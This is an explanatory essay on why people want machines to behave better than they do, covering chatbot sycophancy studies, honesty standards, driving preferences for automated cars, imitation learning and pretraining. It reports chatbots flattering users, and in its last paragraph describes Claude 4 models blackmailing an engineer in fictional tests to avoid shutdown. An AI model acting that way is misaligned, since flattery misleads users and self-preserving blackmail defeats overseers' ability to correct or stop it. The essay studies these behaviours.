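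They also used a Reddit forum, r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Even when the forum had decided the asker was wrong, the models protected the asker's face far more often than the top-voted human comments did. *The Decoder*, a technology news site, describes one such case, in which someone had hung their trash on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their trash home. OpenAI's GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

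To check whether the models simply had more lenient moral standards than Reddit, the researchers took 1,591 conflicts in which the forum had sided with the poster and had an AI rewrite each from the other party's point of view. A model with consistent standards, however lenient, should rarely clear both parties of blame. In 48% of the conflicts, on average, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong. The rate was 15% for the Claude and Gemini models tested, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for the smallest Llama model.

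These tests date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently. Wang's short course project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (2026), repeated the two-sided test on DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers, and found less of this behaviour. A model can also behave differently depending on how people access it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares chat apps with the interfaces programmers use, and points out that companies often tune their apps for warmth and rapport. A test run through a programmer's interface may therefore misjudge what ordinary users see.

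The human responses in this comparison are also unusual. People go to r/AmITheAsshole for a blunt verdict from strangers, who have no relationship with them to protect. The same strangers might be much gentler with a sister or a colleague. The models are clearly more flattering than anonymous commenters, but their behavior may be closer to how people treat their friends.

Users seem to like some of this courtesy. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues looked at 1,445 requests for advice in LMSys, PRISM and UltraFeedback. They found that 38% of the preferred replies validated the asker, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. The preferred replies were also more often indirect. The differences are small, but they matter because developers train models on such choices.

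This can be consistent with the finding that preferred replies in the same collections sounded less human and less warm. That finding covers requests of every kind, including questions about computer code, and a reply can agree with users without being chatty, for example by telling them in a businesslike tone that they did nothing wrong. People who ask for advice may want support more than friendliness.

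### What agreeable advice does

People can like a reply even when its advice is bad, and the 2026 experiments tested how advice they like affects them. In two of the experiments, a total of about 1,600 people imagined themselves as someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done, then wrote to the other party. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to take their side or to challenge them.

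In all three, people whose adviser agreed with them became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. In the live chats, agreement raised their belief that they were right by about one point on a seven-point scale and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about half a point. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. In the messages people wrote, 75% of those whose adviser had disapproved apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose adviser had approved.

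Yet people rated the quality of the agreeable advice 9% to 15% higher. They also trusted the adviser more and were about 13% more willing to return to it. The behaviour people want from a machine seems to differ here from the behaviour they endorse, since they preferred the reply that made them less likely to mend a quarrel they had helped to cause.

The experiments don't prove that separation. They measured what people intended to do rather than whether they apologised, and the researchers didn't show participants the effects and then ask again which adviser they wanted. In the live chats, no one knew who had been at fault, so the challenging chatbot may have misled some people who were right not to apologise. The researchers also compared approval only with disapproval, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. The results therefore don't show how people would respond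 to an adviser that is both sympathetic and critical.

Agreement also raised ratings in the experiment where half the participants believed a person was advising them, so the preference for it isn't specific to machines. It seems to depend more on whether people are giving or receiving advice. Someone who criticizes a stranger's behavior online may still want to hear that their own was fine. This would explain how similar people can write blunt forum comments and like flattery, though nobody tested the same people in both roles.

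Many participants described the flattering chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They may have wanted an impartial adviser and believed they had found one. Basu's students similarly chose the driving style they wrongly thought was their own. If people who want impartial advice mistake agreement for impartiality, they will reward flattery in their ratings.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in a trial with a small number of users, then withdrew it within days after widespread complaints that it flattered people and encouraged bad ideas. This shows that a short trial can miss something that many users object to once they notice it. It doesn't show that individuals changed their minds, because the people who complained weren't necessarily the ones who had liked the update in the trial.

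Removing all courtesy would be a poor remedy. The human advisers in the *ELEPHANT* study validated the asker about a fifth of the time, and a grieving person may need comfort more than correction. When the researchers told models to be less validating, the models stopped validating anyone. Adding "when it is appropriate" didn't help much, because they then tended to apply the instruction to nearly every request or almost none.

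### The white lie

People can be courteous without lying, but the easiest courtesy is often a white lie, told to be kind or to avoid friction. In *Lying in Everyday Life* (1996), Bella DePaulo and colleagues had people keep diaries of their lies. College students recorded about two a day and other adults about one, and both groups generally didn't regard their lies as serious. Many of the lies served the liar more than the listener, so not all of them were white lies.

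Anthropic holds its models to a stricter standard. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude's standards of honesty to be "substantially higher" than those in many accounts of human ethics. For example, many people find it acceptable to say they love a gift they dislike, but Askell and Carlsmith don't want Claude to do this. Claude may still choose what to emphasise and say it kindly. The blogger thezvi quotes this passage in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* and agrees that an honesty rule has to "go all the way".

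OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, sets default behaviours for honesty, personality and style, according to Guo and Wolfe (2026) in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. A version from early 2025 asked models to behave like "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*. That wording discourages flattery but doesn't by itself settle whether a model may ever tell a white lie.

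In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues argue that machines should be held to a stricter standard of truthfulness than people. Human rules against lying depend on intent, because a liar has to know the statement is false. It is hard to say what a language model knows or intends, so such a rule would be hard to enforce. They instead propose a rule against "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Inspectors could test for these before and after a system's release without settling what it intended, and could raise the standard as the technology improved. Evans and colleagues also warn that whoever judges what counts as false could use that power for censorship or propaganda.

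A white lie would normally break such a rule, and a further argument explains why a kind falsehood might matter. Praise is useful only if the speaker sometimes withholds it. Suppose that half of all first drafts are good, and that a polite friend praises every good draft and four fifths of the bad ones. After hearing the praise, a writer should put the chance that the draft is good at

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 56\%$$

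which is barely more than the 50% they started with. Praise from an equally good judge who never flatters would make the writer certain. A friend's white lies affect a few people, who may have learned to allow for them. A chatbot's habit of flattery affects everyone who shows it a draft.

One objection to strict honesty is that tact sometimes requires lying. A chatbot that won't lie can respond to a bad poem by changing the subject or mentioning only its one good line, but this works badly once people know that it never lies. If it says "I love it" whenever that is true, a poet who doesn't hear those words can infer that it doesn't love the poem. A friend who sometimes lies can hide a low opinion by saying them anyway. Defenders of strict honesty have to accept that some people will be hurt, and argue that trustworthy answers are worth it.

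Some evidence exists about what users want, though it mostly concerns falsehoods a machine tells about itself. "Happy to help" and "I'm sorry" are harmless politeness from a person, but from a machine they can read as false claims to have feelings. One person in the *HUMT DUMT* study wrote, "I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry". In one LMSys conversation, a user asked two models how old they were and preferred the one that said it was an AI to the one that claimed to be 30. The low ratings for personal stories in PRISM are also consistent with a dislike of such falsehoods, although users may have found the stories irrelevant rather than dishonest.

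Making a model sound human can require such falsehoods. In one example that Çalık and Akkus used to train their models to be more human-like, the model passes on advice from its grandmother. In the reply they trained it to avoid, the model correctly says that a language model has no personal experiences. A model can also pick up falsehoods from human text without anyone choosing such examples.

We can learn little from these results about white lies that concern the user, such as false praise for a poem. A user can tell at once that a chatbot has no grandmother, but not that it has overpraised their work. People may therefore reject falsehoods they can spot but still reward false praise they don't recognize. Asking them whether they want an honest chatbot wouldn't show whether they do this, because the people who called the flattering advisers "honest" would probably say yes.

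A better test would let people learn that one adviser always says what it thinks and another sometimes praises bad work to be kind, then choose between them. Their choice may well depend on whether they have time to act on criticism. Someone who has written a eulogy might choose the frank adviser a week before the funeral, but the kind one an hour before, when it is too late to rewrite it.

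## Why the wish differs from the conduct, and which should count

Whether a machine should follow what people do or what they want from it depends partly on why the two differ. A driver who keeps one second behind other cars, believes the gap is two seconds, and wants an automated car to keep two seconds as well is mistaken about their own driving. But someone writing a eulogy may want a chatbot to be frank one week and kind the next without being mistaken either time. At least six explanations for the difference are plausible, and each leads to a different prediction.

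| Explanation | Why people want something else from the machine | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken self-image | They want it to act as they think they act | The gap closes once they see a record of their own behaviour |
| Temptation or habit | They would rather not pass on a weakness | They accept the same limit on themselves if they choose it beforehand |
| Change of seat | Being driven feels different from driving | They want the same from a human chauffeur |
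| Different abilities and costs | The machine can do more, or good behaviour costs it less | The gap grows and shrinks with those differences |
| Scale | One policy goes into many machines | They choose differently for all cars than for their own |
| Distrust | They want a margin for an unfamiliar machine's mistakes | The gap shrinks with use |

More than one of these can be true of the same person.

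### Reasons that would also apply to a human chauffeur

The best evidence for a mistaken self-image comes from Basu and colleagues, whose students preferred the driving style they believed was theirs, though that belief was often wrong. In the two situations where students clearly preferred gentler driving than their own, several thought they drove more gently than they did. Several also overestimated how aggressively they drove in the situation where students preferred a more aggressive style than their own. But the same pattern would appear if students called whichever style they liked their own.

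People have an inflated view of other humans too. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2024) describes a representative German survey about predicting who will default on a loan or reoffend. Respondents believed that human experts get 20% to 30% of these predictions wrong, which is probably an underestimate, and they wanted machines to be wrong less than 10% of the time. An inflated view of humans can raise the standard people set for machines, but it can't be the whole explanation, because these respondents wanted machines to do much better than they believed humans do. Shariff's experiment also suggests that something else is involved, since lowering people's opinion of their own driving didn't significantly lower the safety they demanded from a self-driving car.

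Temptation works differently, because the person may know exactly how they behave. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, illustrate it with someone who gives everything in the future half the weight of the present. An investment costs this person 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit one period later. Seen from a distance, both lie in the future, so both count half:

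$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(6) = 1$$

The investment looks worthwhile. When the time comes to make it, the cost counts in full and the benefit still counts half:

$$-4 + \tfrac{1}{2}(6) = -1$$

Dropping back from the car in front brings irritation now and safety later. Someone who favours safety when planning but gives in to irritation at the wheel would set a car at breakfast to leave more room, then close up to the car in front on the way to work. The experiments by de Melo's group support this explanation, since deciding in advance changed people's behaviour even without a machine. The explanation doesn't cover the die-roll experiments, because people who cheat more through a machine aren't using it to avoid passing on their own weakness.

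Moving from the driver's seat to the passenger's can make people want a different driving style from their own, even if they have no illusions and no weakness of will. Basu and colleagues expected to find a difference for this reason, and they cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they weren't in control. Unlike the driver, a passenger has to guess when the car is about to brake. In the country-road experiment by Haselberger and colleagues, participants rated the clarity of the system's state at 3.76 out of 5 for the passive car and 3.47 for a replay of their own steering, so even their own steering was harder to follow when they weren't doing it. Passengers can also feel uncomfortable with a human driver, as most of those surveyed around Würzburg had.

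Moving from giving to receiving doesn't always make people want better behaviour. Someone who goes from giving advice to receiving it may want more flattery than they would offer a stranger. The change of role also doesn't explain why Shariff's participants set a higher standard for a self-driving car than for a human driver. They would have been passengers in both, so the difference must come from something about the machine.

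### What is different about a machine

A chatbot can explain the same thing for the fifth time without getting tired. A self-driving car doesn't get tired of waiting in traffic either, but its passenger still arrives late. The delay matters less to a passenger who can read or sleep on the way than to one who has to watch the road. If this explains the difference between how people drive and how they want a car to drive, the first passenger should want a gentler ride than the second, and both should want a faster one when they have a train to catch. Abilities also matter, which may be why some older drivers preferred a faster style than their own.

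People also think of machines as having nothing to gain. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which an AI or a human upheld moral rules that someone else had set. An example of this role would be checking a clothing company's suppliers for forced labour. People rated the AI more favourably than the human because they suspected it less of ulterior motives. People who bend rules themselves can therefore have a good reason to want a strict machine, if they think humans bend rules out of self-interest and machines have none. They may be overlooking the self-interest of the company that runs the machine.

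Deciding how a whole fleet will drive is different from deciding how to drive one car. Suppose that rolling through an apparently empty junction causes a crash once in ten million times. A driver who does this 1,000 times a year has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a crash that year, and may never think about it. A company that builds the habit into a million cars should expect about 100 crashes a year. A million drivers with the same habit would cause just as many, but none of them decides for the others. The company decides for every car in the fleet, which is more like passing a law.

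People choose differently when they think this way. For example, they approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers but wanted a protective one for themselves. But scale can't explain much of the gap in the driving simulators, because people there rated rides for their own use and had no reason to think other cars would drive the same way.

Distrust as an explanation fits the surveys in which people who trusted automated cars wanted them to drive roughly as they themselves did. In *From Manual to Automated Driving*, Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues (2025) had drivers choose one of three following distances for adaptive cruise control. Drivers generally wanted a longer distance than they kept when driving manually. Exposure to the system raised their trust in automated vehicles, though they felt less safe when its setting didn't match their preference. If distrust explains the longer distance,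 people should choose shorter ones as their trust grows, but a rise in trust doesn't by itself show that they do.

The influence can also run the other way, and some people may distrust a car because they dislike how it drives. Haselberger's participants rode in one simulator on one day, so the system was about equally unfamiliar in every style. They still trusted the passive car more than the replay of their own steering (3.95 against 3.55 out of 5). They also thought its developers took their well-being more seriously (4.16 against 3.61).

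### A study that could tell them apart

A single experiment could test all six explanations. Researchers would record how people drive and then ask each person to choose a following distance for four cases: a limiter on their own driving that they can't override on the road, a human chauffeur, their own automated car, and every automated car in the country. Half the participants would see their driving records before choosing. Everyone would then use an automated car for six months, on some days with time to spare and on others in a hurry. They could change the car's following distance each month.

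Suppose a tailgater keeps a one-second gap but wants an automated car to keep a second and a half. If they also set a limiter on their own driving to a second and a half, temptation is the likely reason for the difference. If they leave their own driving alone but ask a chauffeur for the longer gap, the reason is that they are a passenger. If they want the longer gap only from the automated car, the reason has to do with machines, and their settings from month to month would show whether it was distrust. Choosing a shorter gap on hurried days would suggest that the delay matters to them, and choosing a longer one for all the country's cars would suggest that the number of cars does. If seeing a record of their driving shocks them into changing it, they were mistaken about how they drove.

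The driving experiments mostly lasted a day or two. Researchers have followed people's preferences for longer in conversation.

### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a language model that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. The friendlier versions joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences, while the cooler ones were formal and distant. The researchers produced these differences by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the model's internal activity, which let them vary the strength in small steps. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

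In the first conversation, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had come to find the friendly versions less engaging and the cooler ones more engaging. They rated the two about equally helpful throughout. Developers who collect ratings from single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will like a friendly model after a month. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues more generally that training on collected preferences fixes them as they were when collected, while users and the world keep changing.

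Waiting and asking again doesn't settle what people want, though. As the friendlier versions lost their appeal, their users became sadder each week when the conversations ended. By the end, they were also more interested in AI companionship than users of the less friendly versions. About 23% of all participants came to want their AI more while liking it less, and the researchers estimate that the friendly versions caused this in one additional person out of every 23. A month of friendly conversation had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health.

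This experiment can't show whether the gap shrinks with use, because it didn't record how the participants talk to others. It does show that people's liking for a machine's behaviour can change within weeks, and that their desire for more of it can move in the opposite direction.

### Wanting to want something else

Suppose the tailgater still wants the car to leave more room after six months of riding in it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered one reason to count that wish for more than twenty years of tailgating. He argued in 1971 that people differ from other animals in caring which of their desires they act on. Someone addicted to a drug has a first-order desire to take it. They may also have a second-order desire, a desire about their desires, such as wanting not to act on the craving. Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes the drug but regards the craving as a force that isn't truly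 his own.

An unwilling tailgater is in a milder version of the same position. They follow other cars closely out of impatience and wish that impatience didn't move them. A car that copied their driving would satisfy that impatience, whereas one that left more room would satisfy the desire they want to act on.

The argument doesn't cover every tailgater. Another may enjoy following closely, have no wish to change, and want a gentler car only because they dislike sitting helplessly behind a bumper. This person wants the car to be patient but doesn't want to become more patient themselves, so Frankfurt's distinction gives no reason to rank one desire above the other. They have one preference for driving and another for being driven, and the car should follow the second.

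Sometimes it is the second-order desire that should change. *It's Easy Being Free* says that someone whose desires conflict can change the higher one to fit the lower, and argues that this may even be the more rational choice. For example, a person might tell an assistant to fill their evenings with language lessons because they wish they wanted them. After a month, they realise that the evenings they used to spend talking with friends were good ones, and that they had taken the ambition from somebody else. How they used to spend their evenings was a better guide to what they would endorse than what they told the assistant.

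### Wishes that cost nothing

Economists have traditionally trusted people's choices more than their statements, because choices have consequences. The same reasoning applies to what people say they want from machines. Anyone can say in a survey that cars should leave more room without giving anything up, but a driver who leaves more room on a crowded motorway loses time as other drivers pull into the space.

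Beshears and colleagues accept that people's statements aren't always reliable, but they show that choices with real consequences can be misleading too. At four companies, between 25% and 43% of new employees had joined the retirement savings plan after six months if they had to sign up. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave, 86% to 96% were in it. Employees' own money was at stake both times, and it is hard to believe that the method of enrollment changed how much they valued retirement. At another company, two thirds of those surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of these people planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Someone who trusted only choices would say they never wanted to. Beshears and colleagues reply that it would be strange to work out what is good for someone without considering their own view of it.

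"How Are Preferences Revealed?" lists five warning signs that a choice may not reflect a person's real interests: the person accepted a default, the problem was complicated, they had little experience of it, they were the target of marketing, or the costs and benefits came at different times. Tailgating shows at least two of these. The driver is impatient now, but the danger comes later, and because close following nearly always ends safely, it teaches drivers little about the risk. But the settings a new owner picks for an automated car can show all five. The owner may leave the factory setting alone, not understand the menu, have never ridden in such a car, believe the advertisement, and give too little thought to later journeys. So neither the way people drive nor the settings they first choose should automatically take priority.

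The objection is therefore a reason to test wishes when people face the consequences. A manufacturer could make owners choose a following distance with no default, let them experience the delays, and give more weight to their later choices. Experience often improves choices. New credit card holders pay about four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and few people would conclude that newcomers want to pay more. But Kirk's results are a warning against relying on experience alone, because some people had learned to want more of something they liked less.

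### Wishes at someone's expense

People may also want their own machines to do things they would resent from anyone else's. A commuter might like a car that cuts into the front of every queue, and be furious when another car does it to them. Passing the cost test doesn't help here, since the commuter may want this more with every minute it saves. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. If developers asked users whether they would enjoy a model that could reproduce copyrighted short stories, most might say yes. Adding up those answers would measure the users' enjoyment and leave out the writers. The paper suggests that copyright holders might have a veto, however many users want the model.

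A wish can also harm the person who holds it, as when people prefer flattering advice that makes them less willing to repair a quarrel. One remedy is to give people what they would want if they knew more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this works when people are only missing information or haven't thought something through. It works less well when their values have really changed, because the new values aren't necessarily better informed than the old ones. An assistant that tried to satisfy whatever its user currently wanted might also learn to make the user want things it could easily provide.

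The danger in overriding a harmful wish is that somebody else has to decide what is good for the user. Beshears and colleagues would choose consumer autonomy over government paternalism without hesitation, but they also describe a middle course, which they compare to a doctor giving advice that the patient is free to ignore. They would let institutions steer people only when many different measures of people's interests agree, and only with a default that people can refuse. For example, a manufacturer could make a longer following distance the default if drivers' settings after months of use, their stated wishes and the advice of safety researchers all favoured it. The manufacturer would have much less reason to do so if these disagreed.

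### The standards of a job

People already expect some humans to behave better than they do themselves. A client who can't keep a secret expects a lawyer to keep one, and a patient who forgets half their tablets expects a nurse to give the right dose every time. They can expect this without being hypocrites or misjudging their own habits. The lawyer and the nurse hold information and power that could hurt the people who depend on them. They also accepted stricter standards when they took the job, though the nurse may forget tablets at home too.

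Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should likewise meet standards that suit their role, instead of matching anyone's preferences. They think developers partly do this already. A rater who picks the more helpful of two replies is judging it as an assistant's reply, much as someone who can't cook can judge a restaurant meal. The rating is then evidence about what makes a good assistant, and training on it doesn't aim to match the rater's own writing or personal wishes.

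On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what its user wants, or that a preference in one situation carries over to another. It helps people with hard choices without making the choice for them. It puts their deeper values ahead of a passing request, leaves them free to change those values, and refuses to harm others on their behalf. Such an assistant would refuse the commuter who wants to jump every queue, as a good chauffeur would, however much the passenger insisted. The account also gives an assistant a reason to be honest with a user who rewards flattery.

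Lawyers and nurses have codes that many people shaped over generations, and professional bodies that can stop them from practising. General-purpose AI assistants have nothing comparable yet, and people disagree about what a good one would do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards for these assistants. If a company writes the standards alone, it replaces its users' wishes with its own.

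Such standards also leave many details open. A good chauffeur doesn't tailgate, but could stay either two seconds behind the next car or three. Within that range, the car should follow the passenger's wish, preferably one they have formed after trying the setting for a while. The passenger's own driving is still useful as a first guess before they have expressed a wish. It also records things they know but would struggle to put into words, such as where they would want the car to slow down on a familiar bend.

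## Learning by imitation, from driving records to human text

Imitation learning passes on drivers' bad habits along with their knowledge. Recording more drivers doesn't help, because of what the training process minimises.

### What a perfect copy would do

The engineer starts with $N$ recorded moments. Each one pairs a situation $s_i$, such as the car's speed and surroundings, with the action $a_i$ that the driver took. The policy $\pi$ gives every possible action a probability, $\pi(a\mid s)$, and training adjusts the policy to make this average as small as possible:

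$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi(a_i\mid s_i)$$

Each term is a penalty that rises as the policy gives the driver's action a lower probability. The penalty is zero at a probability of 1 and about 0.7 at one half, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

In a hypothetical driving record, 70% of drivers roll through a certain stop sign and 30% stop. If the policy rolls through with probability $q$, its average penalty at that sign is $-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$.

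| Policy's chance of rolling through | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.64 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.76 |

The policy that obeys the law most often, by nearly always stopping, gets the worst score of the four. The penalty is lowest at exactly 70%.

The same is true in every situation. If $p$ is the distribution of human actions in a situation, the average penalty there is

$$H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi)$$

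The first term measures how varied people's behaviour is, which training can't change. The second measures how much the policy differs from people's behaviour, and it is zero only when the two match exactly. Imitation learning therefore ideally produces a machine that does each thing as often as people do.

More data only makes the copy of drivers' behavior more exact. With 100 recorded drivers, an estimate of the 70% would typically be off by about five percentage points, and with 10,000 by about half a point. Even if nine in ten of these drivers would choose a car that always stops, the calculation doesn't include that preference.

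An engineer can also program the car to always take the most likely action instead of choosing at random according to the probabilities. The car would then roll through this sign every time. If only 30% of drivers had rolled, it would always stop. This method removes bad habits that only a minority of drivers have, but the car repeats the majority's bad habits every time.

### Adding penalties to a driving planner

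Imitation also has a weakness that more data can reduce. A car that drifts slightly from where human drivers would be may reach a situation none of them recorded, and dangerous moments are rare in any record. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), working mainly at Waymo, tried to make the software that chooses a car's path safer in such moments. *Imitation Is Not Enough* used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second clips.

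They combined imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a planner practises in simulation and learns from a numerical reward. The reward consisted of penalties for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge. The table compares planners trained on the hardest tenth of the clips. A failure means hitting something or leaving the road.

| Training | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Distance covered in all scenes, compared with the human driver |
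|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.79% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.21% | 97% |
| Penalties alone | 4.33% | 71% |
| Imitation plus penalties | 2.59% | 88% |

On difficult scenes, the combination had 38% fewer failures than the better imitation method. Across all scenes, it had no clear advantage, failing in 2.81% of clips compared with 2.45% for the imitation method, a difference within the variation between training runs. The planner trained on penalties alone swerved and accelerated abruptly, so imitation contributed something the penalties didn't cover.

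The simulation also affected the results, because the other cars repeated their recorded movements and couldn't react. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures by the combined planner. In 15 of them, the planner had departed from the original route or timing, and a recorded vehicle ran into its car as a result.

Most of this improvement is in skill, since human drivers don't want to crash either. The penalties wouldn't discourage tailgating. At 50 km/h, a driver who stays one second behind the next car is about 14 metres away from it, far outside the one-metre limit, so a planner that learned from tailgaters would follow just as closely without any penalty. The reward didn't cover traffic rules either, so the planner learned those from human drivers and could have picked up the rolling stops that Tesla had to remove from its software. Lu and colleagues suggest adding traffic rules and passenger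 comfort to the reward.

How much a new penalty changes a habit depends on the weight that imitation keeps. Suppose the engineer gives imitation a weight of $\lambda$ and adds a penalty of $c$ for rolling through the stop sign. Training then looks for the $q$ that maximises

$$\lambda\,[0.7\log q + 0.3\log(1-q)] - c\,q$$

The best policy rolls through 45% of the time when $c$ equals $\lambda$, and 7% of the time when $c$ is ten times $\lambda$. This rate never reaches zero as long as imitation has any weight, because a policy that never rolled through would receive an unlimited penalty for every recorded driver who did. An engineer who wants the car to always stop therefore needs a firm rule.

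The size of the penalty has to come from outside the driving record, whether from a law, an engineer's judgement or, as in Theiner and colleagues' method, the answers of people who ride in the car.

### Predicting the next word

Pretraining a language model has the same mathematical form. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, write the score for a document $x$ as a sum over its tokens:

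$$\log \pi(x) = \sum_{j}\log \pi(x_j\mid x_{<j})$$

Here $x_{<j}$ is everything before token $j$. Maximising this sum over a collection of documents is the same as minimising the penalty for failing to predict a driver's actions.

The gap between how people behave and how they want machines to behave appears here too. A programmer with messy code usually wants a model to continue it with clean code. But in the files people write, messy code tends to be followed by more messy code, so a model that predicts these files well will tend to do the same.

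*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether models repeat people's false beliefs because they learn from human text. It calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if the text a model learned from makes that answer likely. The test has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. The best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

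Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same type. In one family, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered, "You smash a mirror," while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

The test exaggerated this trend somewhat. It counted empty answers as truthful, which helped the smaller models because their answers were less informative. About half of the questions also came from a set from which the researchers had removed any that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right. But larger models also did worse when they only had to choose from a list of answers, and they did better on similarly worded questions that involved no popular misconception. This fits the explanation that they had learned people's mistakes more thoroughly.

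These results come from old models, nearly all of which had only been pretrained. A later appendix to the paper reports that models released in 2021 and 2022 were more truthful, though still much less truthful than the human. Lin and colleagues had expected further training with other objectives to help more than making models larger. Developers now routinely give their assistants such training, so a larger assistant won't necessarily repeat more myths. But the problem with the pretraining objective remains. If people often answer a question with a myth, a model that accurately predicts their answers must give that myth a high probability.

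### Text also records ideals

Written text suits imitation better than driving records do because it includes people's judgments of behaviour. The sensors in a tailgater's car record only tailgating, but the driver may have written a complaint about another tailgater or told a learner to leave more room. People also write driving manuals, professional codes, reviews and apologies. To predict all of these well, a language model has to learn what people admire and resent as well as what they do. It can therefore represent the behaviour people want, even if it doesn't behave that way by default.

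Its default behaviour is a blend. If $k$ stands for a kind of text, the probability of a continuation is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_k P(k\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid s,k)$$

*TruthfulQA* includes the question of what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and GPT-3 wrongly answered that you may develop arthritis. Suppose that 60% of the texts containing this question are casual conversations, 70% of which repeat the myth, and the other 40% are medical references, 5% of which repeat it. A perfect predictor that doesn't know which kind of text it is continuing will repeat the myth 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 44% of the time. If something earlier in the text shows that it comes from a medical reference, the rate falls to 5%, even though the predictor has learned nothing new about knuckles.

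Asking for the better kind of answer doesn't always produce it, though. When Lin and colleagues changed the prompt for the largest GPT-3 model, its truthfulness changed significantly, but the share of answers that were both true and informative did not. The prompt that encouraged better answers seems mostly to have produced more answers like "no comment".

Human text is a better guide to how people want other people to behave than to how they want machines to behave. A model trained on it can learn that a good friend sometimes tells a white lie, without learning whether a good chatbot should. Much of what people have written about intelligent machines is fiction in which the machine turns on its makers, which is a poor guide to how people want machines to behave.

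### Sorting the text

A developer can change the blend by removing text that shows unwanted behaviour. Korbak and colleagues compared this with labelling the text. They used automatic scorers to look for offensive language, private information such as email addresses, and Python code that broke the language's style guide. To label the text, they put a "good" or "bad" marker before every sentence or line, then trained the model on all of it. They prompted the finished model with the "good" marker when generating text.

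The labelled model's average score for offensive language was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining. Throwing out low-scoring text also worked well, but on two of the three tasks it moved the model further from GPT-3, which the researchers used as a measure of general ability. Labelling kept ability close to that of ordinary pretraining on most tests. It also meant the model could learn from offensive text, such as a rude forum post about engine repair, without being rude by default.

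The labels change what the ideal solution copies. In the stop sign example, an engineer could label every full stop "good" and every roll "bad". When started with the "good" label, the policy would then copy only the 30% of drivers who stopped. This is still imitation, but it no longer depends on the matching assumption, because the labels indicate what people want.

Labelling from the start of training also worked better than adding labels later. The score for private information was 0.0013 with labels throughout training and 0.0018 with labels only in the second half. The difference was greater under attack, when another model searched for prompts that would make the models reveal private information. The model trained with labels throughout took ten rounds of attack to reach the score that the other model reached after one, but the attacks were still becoming more effective at that point.

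These models were tiny by current standards, with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The researchers also used the same scorers to label the training text and judge the results, so a model could do well by learning the scorers' mistakes. Even without those mistakes, a scorer for offensive language would only roughly measure what a particular user wants.

### Writing the missing text

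Labels can only pick out behaviour that somebody has recorded. If few people have described an AI system behaving well, a developer can add such descriptions. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI. Adding more machine-written documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against what people intend, made the models noticeably more misaligned. Adding more documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

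This supports the view that pretrained models pick up expectations about how an AI behaves and then act on them. It doesn't show that existing human writing contains enough good examples, since the researchers had to create the documents that helped. A developer who chooses what those documents describe is also deciding how a machine should behave, and can't derive that decision from the human text.

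*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced a failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models to similar expectations. In fictional tests, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of their safety training had consisted of conversations with users, but in the tests they acted on their own, using software tools. The researchers think the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about how an AI acts in a dramatic story. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

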